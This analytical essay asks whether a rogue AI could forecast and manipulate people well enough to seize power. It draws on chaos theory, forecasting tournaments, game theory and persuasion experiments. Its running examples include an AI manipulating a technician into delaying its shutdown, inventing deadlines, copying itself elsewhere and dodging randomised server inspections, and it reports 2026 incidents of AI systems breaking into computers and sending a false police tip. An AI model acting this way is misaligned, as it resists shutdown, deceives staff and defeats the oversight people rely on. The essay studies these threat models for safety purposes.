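The AI also doesn't need an exact copy to compare messages. Suppose the technician would agree to one request 70% of the time and to another 40% of the time. An AI that knew these figures would send the first request, even if chaos meant it couldn't know whether she would agree today. It would do better than an AI that knew nothing about her, but she would still refuse 30% of the time, so a plan that depended on her agreement would be a bad one.

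### Replies to the argument from chaos

The statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its details aren't. A team at MIT has used AI to correct the errors of existing weather models two to six weeks ahead, well beyond the limit for detailed forecasts. According to CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts*, the system can predict whether a week is likely to be colder or wetter than usual, but not whether it will snow on a particular Tuesday. It improved on forecasts based on historical averages by twice as much as a leading model did, although the team's Judah Cohen calls its accuracy modest.

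However, the statistics can be unstable too. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that some chaotic systems switch unpredictably between kinds of behaviour, each with its own averages. For example, the technician might be 70% likely to agree when she is calm and 10% likely when she is suspicious. If a chance remark can move her from one state to the other, her long-run average is little help in predicting what she will do this afternoon.

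Chaotic systems can also be steered, because small corrections have large effects in them, just as small disturbances do. For example, a pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough. According to AI Impacts, this kind of control requires corrections that act on the same things as the disturbances and come faster than the Lyapunov time. An AI in conversation with a person might meet both conditions if the disturbances come from outside her, but it couldn't if they come from atoms inside her brain.

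A planner can often avoid the chaotic steps. Skilled pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, instead of trying to predict how it will bounce between the disks. They therefore score mostly where the ball's path is predictable. AI Impacts expects any intelligent planner to prefer less chaotic plans. For example, a rogue AI that couldn't foresee an argument between the technician and her manager might copy itself to another building on a night when neither was at work.

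The argument from chaos may also rule out planning that people already do. If planning requires prediction, and chaos is everywhere, then people shouldn't be able to run airlines or land on the moon, yet they have done both. A defender could answer that people have already found most of the world's predictable patterns, leaving little for an AI to discover. But nobody has shown this, and it would imply that human science is nearly finished.

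The argument from chaos is more convincing against plans in which every step must go as predicted and the AI can't correct anything along the way. AI Impacts describes stories in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which sets off a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons. Chaos makes such a plan absurd for any intelligence, but it is a weak objection when an AI keeps receiving information and has several ways of reaching its goal.

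### Longer horizons and the value of intelligence

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, make a related argument that doesn't require proof of chaos. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and software engineering, but argue that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer.

Over a short period, a sophisticated forecaster can do much better than a simple rule of thumb. Everyone's errors grow as the horizon lengthens, until the sophisticated forecaster does no better than the rule and more intelligence doesn't help. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, where effort improves the forecast.

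They use this to question whether an AI could take control from humanity. Their "short-term" AI does work that people can judge on its own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing a program. A "long-term" AI pursues goals, such as taking over the world, that require planning over years and among many people. It would have to defeat people helped by short-term AI, which is much harder than defeating people without that help. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

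The evidence cited comes from Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests of cognitive ability, grouped by the occupations they later entered.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| *Longer horizons, according to Barak and Edelman* | |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
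| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| *Shorter horizons* | |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 1.2 |

The leaders in the table score well above average but below the professionals. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean, if processing information quickly were the key to leadership.

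AI Impacts objects that this doesn't show that long-term decisions require less skill. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system, and knowing when to use them, may be very difficult, even though extra intelligence helps less. Companies may also have to choose between intelligence and other qualities in their leaders, such as charisma, and this alone could explain why those leaders score lower than doctors.

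The figures for chief executives also fit the theory badly, because scores rise with company size, and the heads of the largest companies score nearly as high as lawyers. Barak and Edelman count decisions as longer-horizon if they stretch further in time or involve more people, so running a large company should depend less on intelligence than running a small one. The averages in the table also differ by less than one standard deviation, so they can't show what would happen if one competitor were much more intelligent than any human.

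Heninger and Johnson partly accept the general idea but reject its conclusion. They think the gap between an AI and people with AI assistants may be smaller than one would expect, but not close to zero, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. A reader of the essay commented that an AI would need only one long plan to work, so showing that most such plans fail isn't enough.

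Barak and Edelman's comparison also assumes that the short-term systems remain aligned with people. They argue that these systems can't have the goal of taking over the world because they have no long-term goals, but they concede that training might produce such goals by accident.

They are sceptical about social manipulation too, and point out that even a large advantage in intelligence doesn't make it easy to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the technician, unlike the dog, would understand a message from an AI and might act on it.

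### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments partly test these claims, because entrants predict real events before they happen. Many of the questions concern governments, companies and markets, so they measure how well an AI can predict the combined results of many people's actions, but provide little evidence of how well it can predict individuals.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal cup that is open to people and machines. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much oil would cost. The entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. Jeffrey Liang built the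 winning system alone, spending less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus and the ten best AI systems, or bots. Each side's forecasts were combined. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

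| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was tiny. If the teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Individually, the professionals still had an advantage, since four of the ten did better than every bot. But professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

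A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best, presumably because many of the bots were weak.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with some of the best records of predicting events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Some of the questions come from data series such as share prices, where a computer benefits greatly from looking up past figures. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and more often require judgement about something new. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions too, which no AI had done before.

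Forecasting scores fall within a narrow range. Harford's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* gives 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. Superforecasters therefore score only about six points higher than ordinary people.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI now matches them. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise them, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, estimates how they would do on today's questions, but admits that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also notes that some market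 questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really about statistics.

Copying market prices is a more serious problem for the argument about rogue AI. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that repeats a market's price is using the knowledge of its bettors. A rogue AI could do this to predict an election, but there is no market on whether the technician will delay a shutdown.

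Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter. It says Metaculus's professionals beat AI "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in spring or summer 2026. Its criticism of the 2024 baseline is still valid, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### A ceiling or a stage in a rise

If AI systems tied with the best human forecasters, both might have reached the limit of what anyone can know about the future, or AI might be improving quickly and have just caught up, in which case the tie would be temporary. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that social systems are only predictable up to a limit but notes that nobody knows where that limit is.

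The speed of the change suggests that the bots will keep improving. Their score rose from −20 to about −1 in roughly a year, and nothing in the results suggests that they stopped at the human level because of a limit on how predictable the world is. The improvement between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance, so it doesn't show whether they are still improving or have levelled off. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute also thinks AI may exceed superforecasters on its benchmark.

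Current AI forecasting systems have weaknesses that their developers can probably fix. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that the systems can't read some web pages, are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that people would make. Developers can give a system only the information available at some past date, compare its forecasts with what happened, then change its instructions and repeat the test as often as they like. The systems can also do things that most people can't, and one read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia.

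Some AI forecasters also seem to make money by betting against prediction markets, which suggests that prices don't already reflect everything knowable. The company FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 in about three months, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Neither result is strong evidence, because three months is a short time and the second case is famous for being one of the best returns in the market's history, so luck may have played a large part.

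Research on human forecasters gives another reason to doubt that chaos sets the current limit. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If exponentially growing errors had set the ordinary forecasters' limit, and their initial error was a tenth of what they could tolerate, then by the formula for the horizon, predicting five times as far ahead would require an initial error 10,000 times smaller. Superforecasters can hardly have been that much better informed. Something else must have limited the ordinary forecasters, such as poor reasoning or ignorance of base rates, which more skill can correct. The calculation doesn't show how much further an AI could improve on the superforecasters.

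### Results by horizon

Barak and Edelman's claim is about plans that take years, and the tournaments barely test forecasting over such long periods. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes that human judgement still has an advantage over longer periods, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions a single study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, and all of its forecasters were human.

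There is more evidence about the last days before an event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,367 events from prediction markets, asking for forecasts at several times before each result. As the result approached, the models took in new information more slowly than the markets did. This counts against the idea that AI has its greatest advantage over the shortest horizons. However, the models dated from 2025 and all got their news from the same search system, so newer models that do their own research may react faster.

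Yang and colleagues also cite two studies in which language models became less accurate as events moved further into the future, even when the models could look up news articles. A rogue AI would have the same difficulty if it relied on what it had learned in training and couldn't update its information without attracting attention.

Tournament questions also differ from those a planner has to answer. They are typically about whether something will happen, whereas an AI choosing between plans needs to know what would happen if it took each action. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions like these. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them and would improve gradually. Vivalt's results on conventional economics experiments are more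 encouraging for an AI planner, since predicting the effect of an intervention is also a conditional forecast.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check because only one of the possible courses of events happens. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on a version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, which shows both the effect of the change and how much the outcome varies anyway. The game is much simpler than the real world, but the tests may show how much worse an AI is at predicting what an action would cause than at predicting what will happen.

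Both AI forecasters and the best human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. They usually start from a base rate and adjust slightly, which works badly when change is accelerating. A rogue AI whose plan took years would need to predict how soon its developers could build a stronger system to replace or catch it.

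## People who react to being predicted, and situations without precedent

The people whose actions decide a forecasting tournament's questions seldom know or care what the forecasters expect, but people a rogue AI was acting against might care a great deal. If the technician suspected that something had studied her habits, she could change them, and a forecast based on three years of her e-mail might then be worse than having no forecast.

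### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is a simple model of this conflict from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ.

Suppose the AI is trying to match the technician, who plays heads with probability q, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The AI wins at a rate of q if it always plays heads and 1 − q if it always plays tails, so the best rate it can achieve is

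max(q, 1 − q).

If a player picks heads 60% of the time, an AI that wins by guessing her choice can win 60% of the rounds. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, the AI wins half the rounds on average, whatever it guesses and however much data it has about her. In a chaotic system, by contrast, better measurement extends a forecast at least a little.

To be safe, the technician has to make each choice equally likely to be heads or tails, even to someone who knows all her earlier choices. Playing heads half the time isn't enough, because someone who strictly alternates between heads and tails does that too, and an AI that notices the pattern will win every round.

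### How well people randomise

Few people can behave randomly unaided. *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who try are usually too predictable. Someone imitating a series of coin tosses tends to switch between heads and tails too often, avoiding runs such as three heads in a row.

A very simple machine can exploit such habits. In the 1950s, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories built one out of electrical relays that played matching pennies against his colleagues. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how it worked. The machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether the opponent had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had changed their choice in between. It stored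 whether the opponent had then repeated or changed their choice the last two times each situation arose. If they had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. Its model of the opponent's habits took up 16 bits of memory. A more recent program for the same game beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

*Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) tested whether people can escape this kind of exploitation. In the experiment, 192 students each played 300 rounds against one of eight bots. Each bot looked for one kind of pattern in the student's moves, used it to predict the next move, and played whatever would beat that move. The simplest bots kept three running counts, such as how often the student repeated a move. The most complex kept 27, and one of these bots counted how often each move followed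 each combination of the student's last two moves.

Against the two simplest bots, 39 of 47 students won more rounds than they lost, so they must have learned to exploit the bot's reactions. Against the two strongest bots, only 8 of 46 broke even or better. The students reported trying equally hard against all the bots, so those who lost hadn't given up.

This experiment bears on whether predictions stay accurate when the predictor acts against people. Brockbank and Vul had earlier recorded people playing each other and calculated how much a bot could win by exploiting each pattern. These calculations ranked the eight bots almost perfectly (r = 0.96). But they implied that every bot would win roughly 40 to 90 more rounds than it lost, whereas the actual margins ranged from about −50 to +50. The data from ordinary play showed which habits were hardest to break, but greatly exaggerated what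 a bot would gain by exploiting them, partly because the calculations assumed ideal conditions for the bot.

People can also learn to randomise better. In an experiment that Brockbank and Vul describe, participants received repeated feedback on their own sequences and eventually produced ones that matched a computer's on the measures they had seen. People also choose more randomly when they face an opponent than when a researcher asks for a random sequence, and professionals' tennis serves and penalty kicks appear highly random. But a tennis player has practised for years and knows exactly which choice the opponent is trying to predict, while the technician may not even know that she has an opponent.

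### Dice, inspections and what they cost

People can make unpredictable choices without practice by using a coin or a computer. In *Mind Reader*, Satat combined 26 predictors, some modelled on Shannon's machine, and tested them against a computer that chose at random. After 997 rounds, the program's error rate was 50%, no better than guessing.

Random timing protects an inspector in the same way. Suppose a rogue AI needs to run something on certain servers for 20 nights, and an engineer who checked them would notice. If she always checks on the first of the month, an AI that has read the logs can pause its work that night. If a random number generator instead gives each night a 10% chance of a check, the AI has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting through all 20 without one. Studying the engineer doesn't improve its chances, because her habits no longer determine when she checks.

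This protection takes work, since checking on 10% of nights means about 37 checks a year. Checking on 5% of nights halves the work but gives the AI a 36% chance of escaping notice. Some checks will come when staff are busy and nothing seems wrong, and the guarantee no longer holds if the engineer starts skipping those. A player who randomises also gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Someone who tosses a coin in matching pennies wins only half the rounds on average, even against an opponent who always plays heads.

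Randomising does the most harm when one option is much better than the other. The technician shouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to shut down a dangerous system, because she would make the wrong decision half the time. An organisation can sensibly randomise the timing of checks or which of several managers must approve a request, but seldom the manager's decision. An AI could still try to predict whatever the organisation doesn't randomise, or get around the randomisation, for example by reading the list of inspection dates.

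### Predicting choices in strategic games

In most strategic situations people don't choose at random, and machine learning can predict quite accurately how a group of them will choose. The traditional prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the game matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random.

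For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 different games. Each player chose between two options after seeing a table of what both players would earn from every combination. The researchers trained a neural network on most of the games and had it predict what share of people would choose each option in games it had not seen.

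| Method of prediction | Typical error, in percentage points | Variation between games explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 9 | 0.92 |
| Psychological model with the same settings for every game | 13 | 0.79 |
| Always an even split | 30 | 0.00 |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 0.22 |

The psychological model assumes that people think only a couple of steps ahead, make mistakes and dislike risk. An AI that expected perfect rationality would have made larger errors than one that predicted an even split every time, presumably because in equilibrium everyone often chooses the same option, while real people choose different ones.

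Predicting play in these games was easy in some respects. Zhu and colleagues left out games like matching pennies, in which the only equilibrium requires randomising. They also gave people a new opponent for each game and didn't reveal the results until the end, so nobody could learn from being exploited. The network also predicted what share of a group would make each choice, not what any one member would choose.

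Predictions of this kind can carry over to games nobody has played before. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, began with a game in which players ask for an amount of money between 11 and 20 and receive a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. They gave GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of reasoning about the opponent, and picked the mixture that best reproduced the choices of fewer than 200 people. Months later they designed a family of 883,320 new games, some cooperative and others purely competitive, and had 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500 of them.

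In the average game, the simulated players assigned people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as the Nash equilibrium did, and 1.54 times as much as GPT-4o did without the special instructions. The improvement is real but modest. If the equilibrium assigned someone's choice a probability of 20%, 1.38 times that would be about 28%. These were all first moves, as in Zhu and colleagues' games.

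When the same players meet repeatedly, the speed of learning matters too. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), four language models played rock, paper, scissors against the same bots that 411 people had faced. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against bots with fixed habits because they detected the patterns sooner, though people eventually won at a similar rate. The fourth, a smaller open model, got worse as the game went on. Neither the models nor the people did much better than chance against the most complex of the fixed-habit bots.

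The researchers also searched automatically for short programs that would predict each player's moves. The best short program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. For the three stronger language models, it also tracked which moves tended to follow which, which suggests that these models built a more detailed picture of their opponents than people did. The opponents were bots with simple rules, so the result doesn't show how the models would do against people, but the models are also at least a year old by late 2026. A lead in the early rounds could be enough for a rogue AI that only needed to succeed before its opponent caught on.

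### Public forecasts

People may also react to a forecast itself if they hear about it. Suppose a company announces what share of its callers will phone on Monday morning. If it forecasts that nobody will, 80% of them do, and every point it adds to the forecast persuades another 0.6% to wait until later. If the forecast is p, the share who phone is

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

A forecast of 80% proves itself wrong, because only 32% then phone. But a forecast of 50% comes true, since f(0.5) = 0.5.

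Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that under fairly general conditions there is a public forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it. Suppose that the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. When the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and when the forecast is 1, the outcome can't be higher. The two must therefore be equal at some value from 0 to 1, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, repeated the conclusion that most self-defeating public predictions of social events have at least one correct version.

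The condition about jumps matters because, although a large crowd of callers may react smoothly, a single person can't partly shut down a server. If the technician always did the opposite of what she was told she would do, neither "she will wait" nor "she will shut it down" could be a correct public forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a model of an ordinary market economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

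Even if a fixed point exists, a forecaster may not find it by trial and error. In 2020, the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for cases in which using a prediction changes the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects someone to default may charge them a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues showed that a forecaster who keeps retraining on the latest data will settle on a stable answer if, among other conditions, people react weakly enough to changes in the forecasts.

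The telephone example shows why. If the company uses each Monday's result as its forecast for the next, a first forecast of 80% leads to results of 32%, then 61%, then 44%, gradually approaching 50%. Suppose instead that 50% is still the correct forecast but people react more strongly, so that each extra point in the forecast puts off 1.5% of callers. A company that starts at 60% will then get 35%, 73% and 16%, moving further from 50% each time.

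### Secret forecasts

A rogue AI would presumably keep its forecasts private, so it wouldn't need to find one that remained true after publication. People could react only to its actions, but those could be enough to change their behaviour. After the third invented deadline, the technician might stop responding to deadlines, and data from before the first one would no longer describe her. Trivedi and colleagues would expect people to abandon a habit faster the more heavily the AI exploited it.

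An action can also reveal a forecast. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver now knows that the agent expects another accident, and may prove the agent wrong by driving more carefully. Similarly, a series of messages about customers' deadlines could show the technician what the sender believes about her.

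Scriven argued that some choices would be unpredictable even if the predictor revealed nothing. Suppose the technician wants above all to prove the AI wrong. She knows what information it has about her, and she can work out everything that follows from it before she chooses. If the information implies that she will wait, she will shut the server down, and if it implies that she will shut the server down, she will wait. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all.

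In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes both sides can finish their calculations. To predict the technician, the AI has to account for her reasoning, including her attempt to repeat the AI's reasoning. The more either side calculates, the more the other has to, so there may be no amounts of computing power that would let both finish. The AI predicts her correctly if only it finishes, but has to guess if only she does. Lewis and Richardson concluded that Scriven had not shown any human choice to be unpredictable in principle.

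Their reply makes the contest depend on computing power, which should worry anyone who expects to face an AI that thinks much faster than people. But the technician need not do the calculation herself. Scriven points out that a prediction can be duplicated by using a second predictor that matches the first. If her company had another copy of the rogue AI's model, it could ask the copy what she was likely to do and then tell her to do something else. This would work only if the copy had much the same data as the rogue AI and answered honestly. She could toss a coin without meeting either condition, but with two equally good options, the AI would still guess correctly half the time.

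### Distribution shift and the Lucas critique

People who aren't trying to be unpredictable may still behave in new ways when their circumstances change. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model learned from and the situation it is now applied to.

One form of this problem is the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. In earlier data, high inflation had tended to go with low unemployment, so governments seemed able to create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But the pattern depended on what workers and employers expected. Once they realised that the government was deliberately raising inflation, they would allow for it when they set wages and prices, and the extra jobs would disappear. Lucas concluded that a pattern observed under one policy is a poor guide to what will happen under another. He wanted economists to model what a new policy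 leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences.

The technician's habit could break down in the same way. She may have spent three years giving way to messages about deadlines because they came from honest colleagues and the deadlines were real. If an AI starts inventing deadlines, it changes the conditions that made her response sensible.

This qualifies Gorman and Armstrong's point that an AI can steer someone by knowing their policy without knowing their values. A policy includes how the person would react to things that have never happened, and no record contains those reactions. To predict them, an AI would have to know something about why the technician gave way, so it would again face the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour.

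Prediction can fail badly outside the original data. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026, *Behavioral Sciences*) examines methods that use language models to predict behaviour from written descriptions of experimental tasks, such as judging how severe a disease is. One such method uses a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, then fits a statistical formula that links those numbers to what people did. Schlegelmilch and Dome found that the models often relied on accidental patterns. For example, if the descriptions of severe diseases happened to be longer than the others, a formula could learn to associate length with severity and then fail on a short description of a fatal disease.

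Under new experimental conditions, the predictions could be wildly inaccurate, and some reversed the true relationship. The standard checks missed the problem, as one would expect if researchers test a formula on data held back from the same experiments, because those data contain the same accidental patterns. A rogue AI that had tested its forecasts only on everyday behaviour could be misled in the same way, and might remain confident in its forecasts when they had become unreliable.

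Prediction can work in new conditions, as Manning and Horton's success with new games shows. But they had defined the family of games in advance, and they stress that no statistical method can guarantee accuracy in arbitrary new settings without a correct account of what causes the behaviour. They also tried instructions with no basis in theory, such as telling the model to imitate a historical figure or pick particular numbers. Some of these instructions matched people's choices well in one version of the money game but failed in others.

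### Precedents for an attempt to seize power

There are no data on how people respond to an AI's attempt to seize power, because no AI is known to have tried. A rogue AI would have to reason from other emergencies.

Wars resemble a takeover attempt in that each side tries to deceive and outguess the other. In February 2022, Russia's leaders apparently expected the Ukrainian government to fall within days. They had large intelligence services and a long shared history with Ukraine, and many of them knew the country well. But President Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, and the army held the city. American intelligence agencies had correctly predicted the invasion, but they also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Both governments misjudged how people would respond to an attack on that scale, and a rogue AI would need to make the same kind of judgement. The case shows that extensive knowledge of a country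 in ordinary times may not be enough, though it doesn't show that an AI would make the same mistake.

Pandemics provide far more data about how whole populations react to danger. In the spring of 2020, visits to American shops and other businesses fell by about 60%. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson attributed only about 7 percentage points of this fall to government orders, so most people had stayed away by choice. An AI might infer that people will protect themselves without being told to once they believe a threat is real. But people might react differently to a misaligned AI because, unlike a virus, it could plan, and they might suspect that it had written the messages they were receiving about it.

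The closest precedents are the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems broke into real computers or took other actions that nobody had approved. Some went unnoticed for a long time. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, according to Fortune and The Business Times. In October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

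Governments took longer to act. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The evaluation group METR published an independent investigation in August, and the Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the attack.

It would be risky for an AI to base a plan on how people have responded to past incidents. From the public record, it might conclude that people overlook small anomalies for weeks, that companies respond by tightening their tests, and that governments take months to respond. But the record contains only the incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't show how long the others have lasted. It also doesn't show how people would react to an AI they believed was trying to take control. Anthropic examined four break-ins by its own models and concluded that the models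 had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. If a model deliberately tried to take control, a company might cut the power within the hour, or its managers might argue for a week about whether the evidence was genuine.

The Lucas critique also applies to these precedents, because each incident gives people a reason to behave differently next time. After October, a model that tried to repeat the Philadelphia incident in one of Anthropic's internal evaluations would have had no live internet connection.

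## Influencing people instead of forecasting them

A rogue AI might have no good precedent for how the technician would respond to a message, but it could send the message and find out. If she hesitated, it could offer another reason to wait, and if she refused, it could try a colleague. It would need some idea of what might work, but it could be wrong several times and still get the delay it wanted.

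### Acting, observing and correcting

Suppose the AI needs five messages to win the technician over, and her reply to each can be friendly, doubtful or hostile. If it had to write everything in advance, it would need a message for every possible sequence of replies, which comes to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81, or 121 messages. If it can read each reply before writing the next message, it has to write only five.

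Feedback can also make up for a poor understanding of whatever one is trying to steer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, needed several language models to write messages as short as those of human debaters. Telling the models how long to write didn't work well, because some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, based on its average so far. If E is the average they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of the data already collected, the remaining messages had to average

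(E − pM) / (1 − p).

A model that should average 50 words but has averaged 60 by the halfway point gets a target of 40. If it then writes 45, the next day's target is even lower. By the end, the models averaged 55 words per message and the debaters 54, although nobody could have predicted how each model would respond to an instruction.

Influencing people is harder than controlling the length of messages, because an AI has to reach someone, see how they respond, work out what the response means, and then try again or move on to somebody else.

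Reaching people can be the hardest part of influencing them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it when comparing the cost of persuading voters with chatbots to the cost of ordinary campaigning. If the technician deletes a message unread, the AI hasn't influenced her and has learned almost nothing about which arguments would persuade her.

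Her response may also be misleading. She might write "fine, I'll wait" and then ring her manager. If she doesn't answer, she may be at lunch or may have forwarded the message to the security team.

The person usually determines how long each round takes. An AI can answer in under a second, but if the technician replies once a day, the AI gets about five rounds in a working week. That is too slow if the shutdown is tonight because, as in a chaotic system, corrections have to come faster than the situation changes.

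The AI must also be able to try again after a failed attempt. A company testing advertisements can fail many times with little harm, but a rogue AI may get no second attempt if the technician reports the first. Predicting which failures she will ignore might therefore matter more to the AI than predicting which message will succeed.

Trial and error can also require a lot of people. Suppose one appeal works on 40% of people and another on 30%. By the usual statistical standard, an AI would have to try each appeal on about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large user base would be enough, but a data centre has too few staff. Nor could the AI test both appeals on the technician alone, because hearing the first would change how she responded to the second.

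### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to change their minds, and then rated it again. The partner was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers didn't tell people which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

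| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

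The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it could say. Its messages averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

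This matters to the argument about rogue AI because the AI won with speed and facts about the subject. If it had also been much better than the debaters at predicting people's reactions, it should have kept some of its lead when it had to write at their pace.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers, whose company had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence.

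### Covert persuasion

All these people had accepted payment to have a conversation. A rogue AI trying to change opinions unnoticed might have to do so during conversations about other things.

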